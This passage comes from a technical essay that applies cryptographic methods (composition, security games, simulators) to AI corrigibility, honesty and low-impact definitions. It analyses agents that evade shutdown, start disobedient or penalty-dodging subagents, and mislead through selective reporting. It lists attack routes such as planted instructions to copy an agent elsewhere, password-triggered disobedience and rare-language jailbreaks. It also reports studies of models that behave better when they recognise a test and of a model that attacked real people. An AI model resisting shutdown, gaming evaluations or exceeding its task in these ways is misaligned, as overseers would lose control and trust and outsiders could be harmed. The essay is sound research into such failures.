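The off switch counts as working if the assistant reaches a shutdown state after waiting and then hearing OFF. But Nayebi defines the shutdown states to include every state the assistant reaches this way, so the definition, taken literally, counts the switch as working even if someone has cut its wire. Obedience then holds by definition, and the reward for preserving the switch is always 0. Defining shutdown independently would fix this, but the proof would then have to cover approved actions that break the switch.

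The third step of the proof assumes that some true message leads to no impact. Suppose the project itself uses up something that the impact penalty counts, while a refusal changes nothing. The assistant can then avoid the penalty only if the human refuses. Since the impact penalty outweighs the task, the assistant would look for a true message that gets the human to refuse, however good the project is.

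Among the remaining messages, the assistant chooses the true one that leads to the best task reward, given how the human tends to respond. Silence counts as truthful. In the project example, with the reserve left alone, an assistant rewarded with the human's actual payoff would warn about bad projects. But if its developers had mistakenly rewarded it for every completed project, it would ask for approval without warning about the bad ones. It would get the maximum score on the first four rewards, while the human's payoff would be −½. Nayebi's proof of net benefit avoids this case by assuming a vigilant overseer who would refuse a project when told nothing about it, but his truthfulness reward doesn't produce that vigilance.

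Using weights to rank priorities can also fail. Benavoli and colleagues show that a fixed weight on obeying a shutdown instruction stops being enough as tasks accumulate. If obeying is worth 10 and each task is worth 3, an agent will give up three tasks to obey, but not four. An infinite weight makes the agent useless because infinity plus 3 is no better than infinity plus 1, so the agent can't tell a good task from a poor one. They recommend a true lexicographic order, in which the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties. Nayebi's sum, which he also calls lexicographic, behaves that way only while the task reward stays within its bound.

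Under a strict order, a robot that ranks "do not kill" above its errands may refuse to drive at all, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown suits the top rank because the instruction is fairly clear and people can prepare for its consequences. Low impact seems a worse fit, since almost anything an agent does might have side effects.

### Does helpfulness include honesty?

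One of the properties may already imply the others, in which case they don't need to be combined. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) defines an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and argues that the three overlap. If being harmed is never in people's best interest, and withholding something that is in their best interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same condition.

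They argue that honesty follows as well, because people value it. If people didn't value honesty, even on reflection, an AI aligned with them would presumably not be honest. They list honesty separately because it deserves particular attention. They also considered adding "handleable", which is close to corrigible.

In cryptographers' terms, this is a conditional implication. In the project example, lies don't reduce the human's payoff, so the AI that reverses everything does as well as the one that reports truthfully and obeys. If each lie reduced the human's payoff even slightly, the truthful AI would do better, and any AI that did its best for the human would be honest. An AI that was merely beneficial might still lie, because the one that reverses everything would keep the human's payoff at 0 or above unless each lie reduced it by more than ½.

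Obedience doesn't follow so easily. An AI could report truthfully, complete every good project and drop every bad one, whatever the human says. It would earn the maximum of ½, but it would ignore a request to stop a good project. Askell and colleagues say that a system that isn't handleable is less helpful and more harmful. That is reasonable if the AI makes mistakes, or if people value the ability to stop it for its own sake. Neither applies here, because this AI is always right and the payoffs don't include any value for control.

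### Is there a strongest definition?

IND-CCA2 implies the other five definitions in the encryption graph. Full shutdown instructability likewise implies the other four shutdown properties, but it implies neither honesty nor low impact. The AI that always says "bad" is instructable but dishonest. An AI that spends the reserve is not low impact, but it could still be instructable if the human didn't mind losing the reserve.

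Askell and colleagues describe another candidate, maximal alignment, in which an agent's only desire is to see someone else's desires satisfied. They acknowledge that such an agent can still fail because it has false beliefs or lacks the ability to succeed. Given the stuck sensor, it would recommend every bad project. They also think an AI very likely cannot be maximally aligned with two different people, because some of those people's desires will conflict.

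*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* comes closer to the cryptographers' method, with an informal diagram whose arrows are implications. The arrows lead to "impact alignment", which an agent has if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. An agent that does nothing trivially meets this definition. Impact alignment is the weakest notion in the diagram, because the others are supposed to imply it and it need not imply them.

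One of these implications is also in doubt, namely that an agent is impact aligned if it is intent aligned (roughly, it tries to do what people want) and capability robust (it performs well on its objective even in unfamiliar situations). A commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* asks in what sense an AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous AI lacks capability robustness. Until someone defines "performs well", nobody can prove or refute the implication.

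Joining the other definitions with "and" produces a strongest definition, but it is useful only if some worthwhile system meets it, as Cramer and Shoup's encryption scheme met IND-CCA2. The AI that reports truthfully and obeys meets the combined definition in the project example, where the rules are simple and the AI knows everything that matters. Nayebi's Theorem 1 is the closest published equivalent, for a one-round game and under the assumptions described above.

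Proving that one definition implies another also requires both to apply to the same kind of object, as all six encryption definitions do. The three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish apply to different kinds of object, namely a model's behaviour, a whole deployment and a future AI's goal. A proof that one ideal implies another would first need a formal model that includes all three objects.

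## Whether the properties survive when systems are combined

The project example had one AI and one human. But AI systems often work in teams or start other AI systems to help them, which raises the question of composition, or whether properties that hold for each system alone still hold when the systems are combined.

### Secure once, broken twice

The one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. Both are strings of bits, and encryption uses an operation called XOR, which flips the message bits wherever the key has a 1. If people use each key only once, the secrecy is perfect, because any ciphertext could have come from any message of that length under exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely.

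Suppose someone uses the key 0111 for two messages, 1010 and 0110. The ciphertexts are 1101 and 0001. An eavesdropper who XORs them gets 1100, which is also the XOR of the two messages, because the key cancels out. She learns where the messages differ, and if she already knows one of them, she can work out the other.

That failure comes from breaking a rule about keys, but zero-knowledge proofs can fail even when the prover follows every rule. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Formally, an efficient algorithm called a simulator, which doesn't know the prover's secret, must be able to imitate everything the verifier sees. The verifier could have run the simulator herself, so she learns nothing from the conversation beyond the statement's truth.

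Goldreich and Krawczyk, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that the original definition doesn't survive running one proof after another. Even stronger versions don't survive running proofs in parallel, and Goldreich (2003) notes that this was true of every version then known. A toy protocol shows how parallel runs can go wrong. The prover has a secret and can compute a function f that nobody else can. The verifier chooses one of two options:

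- She sends a number, and the prover replies with f of that number.
- The prover sends a random number. If she replies with f of that number, the prover tells her the secret.

In a single run, the first option gives the verifier one meaningless value, and the second requires a value she can't compute. With two runs at once, she picks the second option in one run, forwards the prover's number to the other, and gets the answer she needs. The attack fails if the runs take place one after the other, because the run that requires the answer ends before she has it.

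### Universal composability

One response is to write a new definition for each setting in which people will use a protocol. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, objects that such definitions keep getting more complicated and still cover only the settings their authors thought of. He instead defines security for a single run of one protocol, but strictly enough to cover every setting.

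Take commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. Alice commits to a bit, Bob can't see it, and when she opens the envelope later she can't have changed it. The definition has four parts:

1. **The ideal functionality** is an imaginary trusted party that does the job perfectly. Alice gives it her bit, and it tells Bob only that she has committed. When she asks it to open the envelope, it tells Bob the bit.
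2. **The real protocol** is what Alice and Bob run without a trusted party. An adversary may interfere with their messages or take control of one of them.
3. **The simulator** is an adversary in the ideal world. It can deal only with the trusted party, and it has to make the ideal world look like the real one.
4. **The environment** is everything else, including users and other protocols. It chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and talks to the adversary throughout. At the end it outputs 1 or 0, as its guess about which world it was in.

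The protocol realizes the functionality if, for every adversary, there is a simulator such that for every efficient environment the difference

| Pr[output 1 in the real world] − Pr[output 1 in the ideal world] |

is negligible. Any damage an adversary can do to the real protocol could then also have happened with the trusted party. In an older version of this definition, the environment was involved only before and after the run. Canetti notes that some natural protocols meet the older version but become insecure with as few as two simultaneous runs.

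When a larger protocol calls the ideal functionality as a subroutine, the composition theorem lets us replace every call with a run of the real protocol, and no efficient environment can tell the difference. The proof replaces the calls one at a time. If an environment could detect one of these replacements, then that environment combined with the rest of the larger protocol would distinguish the real protocol from the functionality, which the definition rules out. If each replacement changes the probability that the environment outputs 1 by at most ε, then k replacements change it by at most kε. The proof that the pair of ciphertexts meets IND-CCA1 also changed one component at a time.

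*Universally Composable Commitments*, by Canetti and Fischlin, shows that no two-party commitment protocol meets the definition in the "plain model", which has no trusted setup. Suppose the adversary controls Alice. The simulator has to give her bit to the trusted party when she commits, so it must work out the bit from her messages. It can't rewind the conversation, because the environment observes it as it happens. But if the simulator can work out the bit without rewinding, a cheating Bob in the real world can run the simulator on the same messages and read the bit before Alice opens the commitment.

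One solution is for a trusted source to publish a random string. In the ideal world, the simulator chooses this string itself, along with a hidden key that the real Bob doesn't have. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, instead removed the need for trusted setup by changing the definition to give the adversary and the environment extra computing power.

### Three clauses about new agents

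The closest thing to composition in the corrigibility literature is the requirement that a corrigible agent create only corrigible agents. Soares and colleagues include it in both of their lists from 2015, but the two versions differ. The informal version requires new agents to be corrigible, which includes meeting this same requirement, so it applies to every later generation. The formal version requires only that new agents obey shutdown commands. Read literally, it allows an agent to build an obedient successor that builds disobedient ones.

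They also prove that utility indifference does badly on this point. Suppose an agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores shutdown commands is worth 10 to the agent's normal goal, and software that obeys them is worth 9.99. If someone presses the button, machinery that ignores it does 1,000 units of damage, as measured by the shutdown goal. The compensation term cancels this damage exactly, so the agent chooses the software that ignores shutdown commands. Theorem 6 shows that it would do so however small the gain and however large the damage.

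Nayebi extends his one-round game to many rounds and adds an action that starts a new agent. His condition C3 requires every new agent to shut down on request, leave the switch alone and meet C3 itself. Theorem 3 bounds the chance of failure over the whole game, but it assumes that each new agent inherits an exact copy of the five rewards. It also counts only the first assistant's failures, so a lie by a new agent doesn't count. We could apply the theorem to each agent separately and add up the bounds, so that twenty agents with a 1% chance of failure each would have at most a 20% chance that any of them fails. But each agent waits for approval, so the human would have about twenty times as many requests to answer, and inheriting the rewards doesn't keep the human vigilant.

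The theorem also applies only to agents that give later rounds very little weight, because it requires each safety margin to exceed the most that later rounds could be worth. Nayebi's conditions make the weights on deference, switch access and truthfulness all larger than the weight on low impact, and together they force the discount factor γ below one tenth, although he suggests that values up to one third are possible, depending on the impact penalty. The bound also contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ below one tenth and a game of ten rounds, that sum is over a billion, so the bound is informative only if the learning and planning errors are extremely small. For agents that give later rounds more weight, he proposes clipping the rewards.

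The first agent cannot, in general, rely on inspecting a new agent instead of on inheritance. In Proposition 4, Nayebi considers an agent that runs some program and misbehaves if the program ever finishes. Deciding whether this agent will ever misbehave means deciding whether the program halts, and no algorithm can do that for every program. People can still prove things about particular agents, as cryptographers do about particular schemes. But somebody has to design new agents so that a proof is possible, or settle for checking a limited number of steps.

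Hudson's recursive version of the corrigibility transformation changes the agent's goal by subtracting a penalty for any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal. The penalty must be larger than the gap in value between the best and worst actions. Suppose a disobedient helper is worth 10 under the original goal, an obedient helper 6 and no helper 3. The gap is 7, so a penalty of 8 brings the disobedient helper down to 2, and the agent builds the obedient one. The agent also scores the obedient helper as though the helper could refuse updates, so the prospect of someone correcting the helper doesn't deter the agent from building it.

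Theorem 3.6 guarantees no loss of performance before the first update request, but only relative to the penalised goal. In this example, the agent scores 4 less on the original goal than it could have.

| Clause | What new agents must do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, formal version | obey shutdown commands | nothing, but it comes with no method |
| Nayebi's C3 and Theorem 3 | obey, leave the switch alone and pass these rules on | starting an agent copies all five rewards |
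| Hudson's recursive corrigibility | have recursively corrigible goals | someone can list every action that creates any other kind of agent |

The hard part is specifying Hudson's list. He leaves open what counts as creating an agent, and suggests that for now the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss an agent that starts a helper by prompting an existing model, which involves no training. None of the three clauses applies to agents that the AI works with or hires but does not create.

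### Escaping an impact penalty through a subagent

A second agent can also defeat an impact measure. Stuart Armstrong argued this in 2020 against attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could itself achieve. In the earlier example of a room with two vases, the auxiliary goals are to put flowers in each vase. The agent builds a robot that will smash through both vases to finish the task unless the agent tells it to stop. Because the agent can stop the robot, it keeps its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals.

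1. Building the robot has no penalty. The agent could still stop it and put flowers in either vase, so what the agent can achieve hasn't changed.
2. The agent then does nothing, and the robot smashes both vases. Doing nothing is the baseline, so it never has a penalty.

Inaction rollouts catch this robot because they predict that the vases will be broken if the agent builds it and then does nothing. But Armstrong's subagent avoids the penalty by helping or hindering its maker as needed to keep the maker's abilities exactly where they would have been without it. In this room, it could leave both vases alone and do whatever it liked with the rest of the house. With a longer list of auxiliary goals, it could give its maker whatever was needed for any of them. The penalty stays at 0 however powerful the subagent becomes, and it doesn't require the subagent to preserve the abilities of the people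 in the house.

### Agents that are fine on their own

Separate agents can cause problems even if nobody deliberately combines them into one system. No published theorem seems to establish when obedience, honesty and low impact survive composition, so we constructed the cases below to test whether they do.

Suppose ten agents share an emergency reserve of 100 units, and each may use 10. If each agent uses its full 10 units, they empty the reserve, even though none exceeds its limit. We could prevent this by setting a limit for the group and dividing it by ten, but whether this works depends on how we measure each agent's share.

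Suppose each emergency requires 25 units, and the impact measure counts only whether the reserve could cover an emergency. If we compare what happened with a world in which one agent alone had done nothing, that agent's impact is 0, because the other nine would still have left only 10 units. The same is true of every agent, even though together they left the reserve unable to cover an emergency.

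If we instead measure each agent's impact from the state the previous agent left, the eighth agent, which takes the reserve from 30 units to 20, has an impact of 1 and the others have an impact of 0. Measured this way, the group's impact is never more than the sum of its members' impacts. This holds for unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, as long as every agent uses the same measure and nothing else changes the world. Under those conditions, dividing the limit among the agents works, which gives a small composition theorem for limited impact. Like the bound of kε, it gets worse in proportion to the number of parts, and whoever divides the limit has to know that number in advance.

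Honest agents can together mislead a buyer without intending to. In the earlier pressure-test example, one pass doubles the odds that the machine is sound, here from 1:1 to 2:1. Two sales agents have each seen the report of the same passed test, and each tells the buyer, "The machine passed a pressure test," without knowing about the other. Either statement alone would correctly leave him 67% sure that the machine is sound. But he assumes they mean two different tests, so his odds rise to 4:1, or 80%. If he needs to be 75% sure to buy, he buys after hearing both statements but would not have bought after hearing only one.

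They left out only which test it was. If each had given the test's date, he would have counted it once. If there had been two separate passes, 80% would have been right. Honest reports therefore combine safely if they identify their evidence and the listener knows how that evidence is related, which is much more than the simple definition of honesty requires.

A pipeline built from honest parts can also mislead. Suppose three agents each run one test and truthfully report the result, for a total of one pass and two failures, and a fourth program forwards only the pass. The pipeline misleads the buyer just as the single selective agent did.

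Obedience can fail when systems are combined. Suppose two AIs each shut down whenever someone asks, but for reliability, each also restarts the other if it finds it switched off. Each is obedient on its own, but when they run together, neither stays off unless someone stops both at once.

Caution doesn't always survive when systems are combined either. If two AIs can each run a hospital's ventilation, switching off one is harmless because the other takes over, but switching off both is harmful. Each AI is cautious as long as the other is running, but the pair, like the AI that juggles dynamite, can't be switched off safely.

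### Combining requirements on one system

One theorem from 2026 does combine AI components. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe an AI system by its learning and inference algorithms and judge it with a predicate φ, a rule that marks each combination of prompt, context and result as valid or not. A system is p-complete if, with no attacker interfering, its results are valid with probability at least p. (They also define a security game for systems under attack.)

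Often φ is a conjunction of two requirements, φ₁ and φ₂, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Villa and colleagues build a system for both out of two parts. A "creative" part aims to meet φ₂ and proposes a result. A "boring" part checks the result against φ₁. If it accepts, the user gets the result, and otherwise the user gets an empty answer. Theorem 1 states that if both parts are complete and secure, so is the whole. If their probabilities of success are p₁ and p₂, the proof gives

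p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

With p₁ = 0.98 and p₂ = 0.99, the whole succeeds at least 97% of the time. If each part succeeds only 50% of the time, the bound is 0, which is true of any system.

But whether the bound holds depends on how φ treats an empty answer. Suppose the creative part always gives helpful but harmful answers, and the filter never makes a mistake. Each part does its own job perfectly, so the bound implies a success rate of 1. But the filter rejects every answer, so the user gets nothing, and if an empty answer isn't helpful, the success rate is 0.

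We could count every empty answer as valid, and then the proof works. But a system that never answers would be a trivial satisfier. A better repair is to add the probability q that the creative part's proposals already meet φ₁. The whole succeeds if the proposal meets both requirements and the filter judges it correctly, so

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ + q − 2.

With q = 0.9, the earlier figures give at least 87%. This calculation isn't needed for harmlessness alone, because if an empty answer is harmless, the user can get a harmful answer only when the filter makes a mistake.

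Even with the repair, the theorem covers only the combination of two requirements on a single result, where the filter has access to everything it must check. Combining systems, as with the ten agents and their reserve, can cause harm that isn't in any single result. A filter that checked each agent's request for 10 units would approve all ten, and each approval would be correct on its own. To catch the problem, φ would have to apply to the group's whole history, which no single agent's filter has access to.

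Villa and colleagues find the same difficulty in Conseca, a system that writes a security policy for each task and checks an agent's proposed actions against it. Because Conseca checks actions one at a time, an agent compromised by an attacker could propose a series of steps that look harmless individually but together cause harm.

### An ideal functionality for alignment

Canetti's method would handle combined systems properly, because its environment includes every other system. To use it, someone would have to describe a trusted party that does what an aligned AI should do.

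This seems possible for shutdown. The functionality could be a trusted gatekeeper that passes an AI's actions on to the world. When an authorised person says "stop", the gatekeeper blocks all further actions from that AI and from anything it has started. Canetti's functionalities can include deliberate weaknesses, so this one might allow a five-second delay. A real stop button would realize the gatekeeper if no efficient environment could tell the two apart, whatever the AI did. The two AIs that restart each other would fail this test, because they would stay off under the gatekeeper.

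The shared reserve could also have a gatekeeper, a trusted account that never pays out more than the group's limit. But all ten agents would have to use the same account, and Canetti's basic theorem applies to separate runs that share nothing. Later work extends the theorem to runs with shared parts.

Honesty is harder. A gatekeeper that allowed an AI to say only what it believes would need the AI's beliefs as an input.

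For alignment as a whole, the trusted party would have to know which results are correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that no algorithm can implement their φ. The trusted party in a cryptographic definition is also imaginary, but a few lines are enough to describe what the one for commitments does, and few people dispute the description. People do disagree about φ. Villa and colleagues expect conflicts between users, developers and regulators, and note that without regulation the model's developer decides. If the developer wants a model to say that elephants can fly, a model that says so is meeting its objectives.

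Even with the shutdown gatekeeper, someone must decide who counts as authorised and what happens when one authorised person says "stop" and another says "carry on".

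## Testing a definition against an adversary

Carey and Everitt define obedience in one fixed causal model, with no adversary trying to make the AI ignore a request to stop. A security game would add that adversary and test whether the AI still stops. Nobody seems to have published a definition of obedience in this form, so we constructed the game below.

### Obedience as a security game

1. A challenger starts the AI in its working environment.
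2. The adversary interacts with the system for a limited time, in whatever ways the attack model allows.
3. The adversary picks a moment, and the challenger then sends a genuine stop request through the official channel.
4. The adversary may continue for a short grace period.
5. The adversary wins if the AI, or anything it started, is still running when the grace period ends.

A system is obedient against a class of adversaries if none of them wins with probability above some limit ε.

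Step 3 implements the intervention do(H = 0). The challenger sends the request whether or not a person in that situation would have sent one, so the flattering chatbot can't pass by making sure nobody asks.

If ε is 0 and the class of adversaries includes one that does nothing, a system that is obedient in the game is also obedient by Carey and Everitt's definition in the same environment. The converse fails for a chatbot that obeys every stop request unless a certain password has appeared in the conversation. If nobody in the causal model ever types the password, the chatbot is obedient by their definition, but an adversary who knows the password always wins the game.

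Carey and Everitt require certainty, which no test can establish. We also can't ask for a negligible failure rate, because "negligible" describes how a rate shrinks as a security parameter grows, and an AI model has no such parameter. So ε has to be a fixed number, chosen according to how many attempts the adversary gets. If ε is one in a million, an adversary with a single attempt almost never wins. With a million independent attempts, it could win at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

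### Who the adversary is and what it may do

| Adversary | What it controls | How it might win |
|---|---|---|
| A user | messages to the AI | convinces the AI that the stop request is a forgery |
| The environment | web pages, emails and tool results that the AI reads | plants an instruction to start a copy on another server |
| A designer's error | the training data or the reward | teaches the AI to obey only requests in English |
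| The AI itself | everything the AI can do | starts a helper that ignores requests |

The attack model also has to exclude wins that give no information about the AI. If the adversary may cut the wire that carries the stop request, every AI that waits for the request loses. It is hard to decide which attacks to exclude. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the same difficulty for image classifiers. An adversary that may change each picture only slightly is too weak, because real attackers put stickers on stop signs, but one that may change anything is too strong, because it could repaint the stop sign as a yield sign.

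The lecture's solution, from work by Goldwasser and colleagues, changes the goal by allowing the classifier to say "I don't know". The classifier must be right or abstain on an adversary's inputs, and it may abstain only rarely on ordinary inputs.

The same idea deals with the cut wire. Suppose the overseer's console sends the AI a signed and dated "carry on" message every second, and the AI shuts down when the messages stop. Cutting the wire now switches the AI off, so the adversary loses. A further requirement, that the AI rarely shuts down when nobody interferes, rules out an AI that meets the definition trivially by never starting. However, anyone who can reach the wire can switch off the AI, which would be dangerous if the AI ran a hospital's ventilation.

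Treating a designer's error as an adversary means requiring protection against the worst error in some class, not just typical ones. Errors aren't deliberately aimed at weak points, but attackers can exploit them. For example, Villa and colleagues describe models whose safety training covers only a few common languages and formats. An attacker can write a harmful request in a rarer language or an encoding that the model can interpret but its safety training didn't cover.

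If the AI itself is the adversary, every AI fails a test of whether it will stop, because an adversary that chooses the AI's every action will choose not to. The game can still test the machinery around the AI, such as a power switch or the gatekeeper from the previous section. Passing this test shows that people can stop the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI is obedient. Some machinery can't pass. For example, Gluch and colleagues present a 2025 theorem by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, a filter that needs much less compute than the model it guards cannot reliably detect harmful prompts if the model is maliciously built to work with them.

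Honesty and low impact are harder to turn into games. An honesty game has the same problem as an honesty gatekeeper, because the challenger would need the AI's beliefs to declare a winner. Ren and colleagues' benchmark approximates such a game by using pressure prompts as the adversary and treating the AI's answers to neutral prompts as its beliefs. In an impact game, the challenger would have to work out the baseline. The challenger can do this in a gridworld by rerunning the same events without the agent, but not in a company's email system.

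### A game for helpful and harmless systems

Villa and colleagues wrote a single game for everything their predicate φ covers. The adversary always chooses the prompt, and it wins if the result fails φ. Four on/off settings in the attack model determine whether the adversary may also see the trained model, add material to the training data, supply the context read along with the prompt, or query the model without seeing inside it.

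Some results would fail anyway, so the score subtracts them:

advantage = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p),

where p is the system's completeness, the probability of a valid result without an attack. If p is 0.97 and an attacker gets invalid results 10% of the time, the advantage is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07.

The subtraction can make an insecure system count as perfectly secure. Villa and colleagues present completeness as behaviour without an adversary, but they require valid results for prompts from any efficient algorithm that hasn't seen the model. One such algorithm prints a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. If this jailbreak always works, p is 0 and no adversary can have a positive advantage. Users therefore need to see both numbers. Measuring p on ordinary users' prompts would also fix the problem, because jailbreaks would then count against security.

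Someone still has to specify the predicate φ, and usefulness is especially hard to define. Villa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers "What is my next meeting?" with "The one after your current meeting", which is correct but useless.

φ is easier to write for obedience because the only valid result after a stop request is shutdown. But φ evaluates one prompt, context and result at a time, so it would not detect a helper that the AI started an hour earlier.

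A second predicate, ψ, rules out trivial wins, such as training a model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. When the attacker may alter the training data, Villa and colleagues say ψ should depend on the alterations and the final exchange, but they don't give a rule for how much alteration makes a win trivial.

### A conflict between privacy and usefulness

Despite these gaps, researchers can use games to prove how some properties relate. Villa and colleagues prove that a standard definition of confidentiality for training data conflicts with completeness. In the confidentiality game, the adversary supplies all but one of n training examples and two candidates for the last. The challenger picks one candidate at random and trains a model on the resulting n examples. The adversary examines the model and guesses which candidate was used. Let ε be the largest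 amount by which any adversary's chance of guessing correctly exceeds ½.

Now take a system that learns to label pictures as "cat" or "dog", and is right with probability p. The proof changes the training data one example at a time, like the earlier proof about pairs of ciphertexts:

1. After training on n correctly labelled pictures, the system labels a new picture correctly with probability p.
2. Swap every label in the training data. A system that starts with no idea what the words mean will learn them the wrong way round, so it is now right with probability only 1 − p.
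3. Get from the first set of labels to the second by swapping one label at a time. Each swap changes the probability of a right answer by at most 2ε, because otherwise an adversary could detect the swap by showing the model a new picture.
4. The n swaps together change it by at most 2nε, so p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nε, which gives p ≤ ½ + nε.

With 10,000 pictures and an ε of one in a million, the system is right at most 51% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. No useful system can therefore meet both definitions, which is a stronger relation than a separation.

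The conflict depends on how small ε has to be. With 10,000 pictures, the bound allows an accuracy of 99% once ε reaches about one in 20,000. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 10.5, which excludes nothing because accuracy can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore rules out the negligible advantage that cryptographers usually demand, but not weaker privacy that might still be worth having.

Villa and colleagues suggest removing confidential data before training, handling it separately during training, or adding a condition to φ that results must not reveal it. All three require a way to recognise confidential data, which is another predicate that someone has to define.

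### What an algorithm can check

Even after someone has chosen a definition and filled in every blank, a program may be unable to determine which agents meet it. As described earlier, Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his definition of corrigibility. A program can find any possible violation by simulating every possible run for longer and longer, but if no violation is possible, the search never ends. Nayebi argues that oversight methods such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a judge, don't remove this limit.

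The theorem requires unlimited time and memory. If an agent and its environment have only m bits of memory between them, they have at most 2ᵐ possible states, and a program could in principle check them all. This is impractical because 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Building only agents that allow a proof would help more, but Nayebi doubts that people will accept that restriction.

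He proposes checking only the first H steps. He states in Proposition 5 that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The algorithm simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect privacy, and takes the average. It outputs "safe" if the average is below ¼.

But an agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten will average about 0.1 and pass. With enough runs, the test can reliably reject agents that violate corrigibility in clearly more than a quarter of runs, which is a much weaker guarantee than the one in the proposition.

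Lowering the threshold doesn't fix the proposition as stated. An agent could fill in a giant sudoku at random and misbehave only if it happens to solve it. Its probability of misbehaving is exactly zero if the puzzle has no solution, and tiny but positive otherwise. An algorithm that could quickly distinguish these cases could quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do that.

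A program can still test whether the failure rate exceeds a chosen level, such as one in a thousand. It needs a simulator for the agent's whole environment, including the people in it, and a way to recognise every violation. An agent that waits until step H + 1 to commit a violation will also pass.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

If an agent fails each independent trial with probability p, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher at 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

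n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Establishing a failure limit of one in a hundred takes 299 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. If a single failure occurs, the one-in-a-million limit takes about 4.7 million trials. Even that limit may be too high, because a service with 100 million conversations a day could meet it and still fail 100 times a day.

These figures assume that the trials resemble deployment. An adversary breaks this assumption because it doesn't choose its inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes an AI ignore stop requests. Three million random prompts have about a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the prompt can use it every time. Random trials therefore measure something like completeness on ordinary prompts rather than security. Cryptographers cover every efficient adversary at once by showing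 that any successful attack on the scheme could be used to solve a problem they assume is hard, but alignment has no established assumption of this kind.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI may also behave differently in trials than in deployment because it can tell them apart. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often say they are in an evaluation, guess what it is testing and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Monitoring deployed systems could catch some failures that trials miss, but monitoring is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

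A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it, in which case testers would need no extra trials. In the worst case, the model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test and never suspect one in deployment. If such a model suspected a test in 90% of trials, only the other 10% would be informative, so testers would need 30 million trials instead of three million.

The evidence so far doesn't show where current models fall between these extremes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined the model with interpretability tools. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal states linked test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

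In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

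Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. So models' guesses about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether they notice they are being tested.

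A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning says the situation is simulated. By that standard, an AI in the obedience game that ignores a stop request because "this is only a test" would still lose.

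### Searching for counterexamples to the definitions

A system could pass every test of a definition that is itself wrong, so the definitions need to be tested too. A program can help test a claim that one formal definition implies another. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, a policy either manipulates people or doesn't, and then obeys requests, inverts them, always stops or always continues. A program can check all eight combinations. Four are shutdown aligned, and exactly one of those is disobedient, the manipulate-and-invert chatbot that Carey and Everitt used as their counterexample. Three policies are obedient and ensure vigilance, and all three are beneficial, as Proposition 6 implies.

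One counterexample refutes an implication, but finding none in one small model doesn't prove that the implication holds in others. The number of policies to search also grows quickly. An agent that makes one yes-or-no decision after five yes-or-no observations has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible policies.

Checking a counterexample requires judgement when the question is whether a definition captures what people mean by a word. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether language models could do this for 20 everyday concepts, such as friend, game and lying, in *The Counterexample Game*. A philosopher wrote a simple definition of each concept. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 1,200 cycles, in chains of ten. Three other models took turns at random for another 6,000, in chains of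 50.

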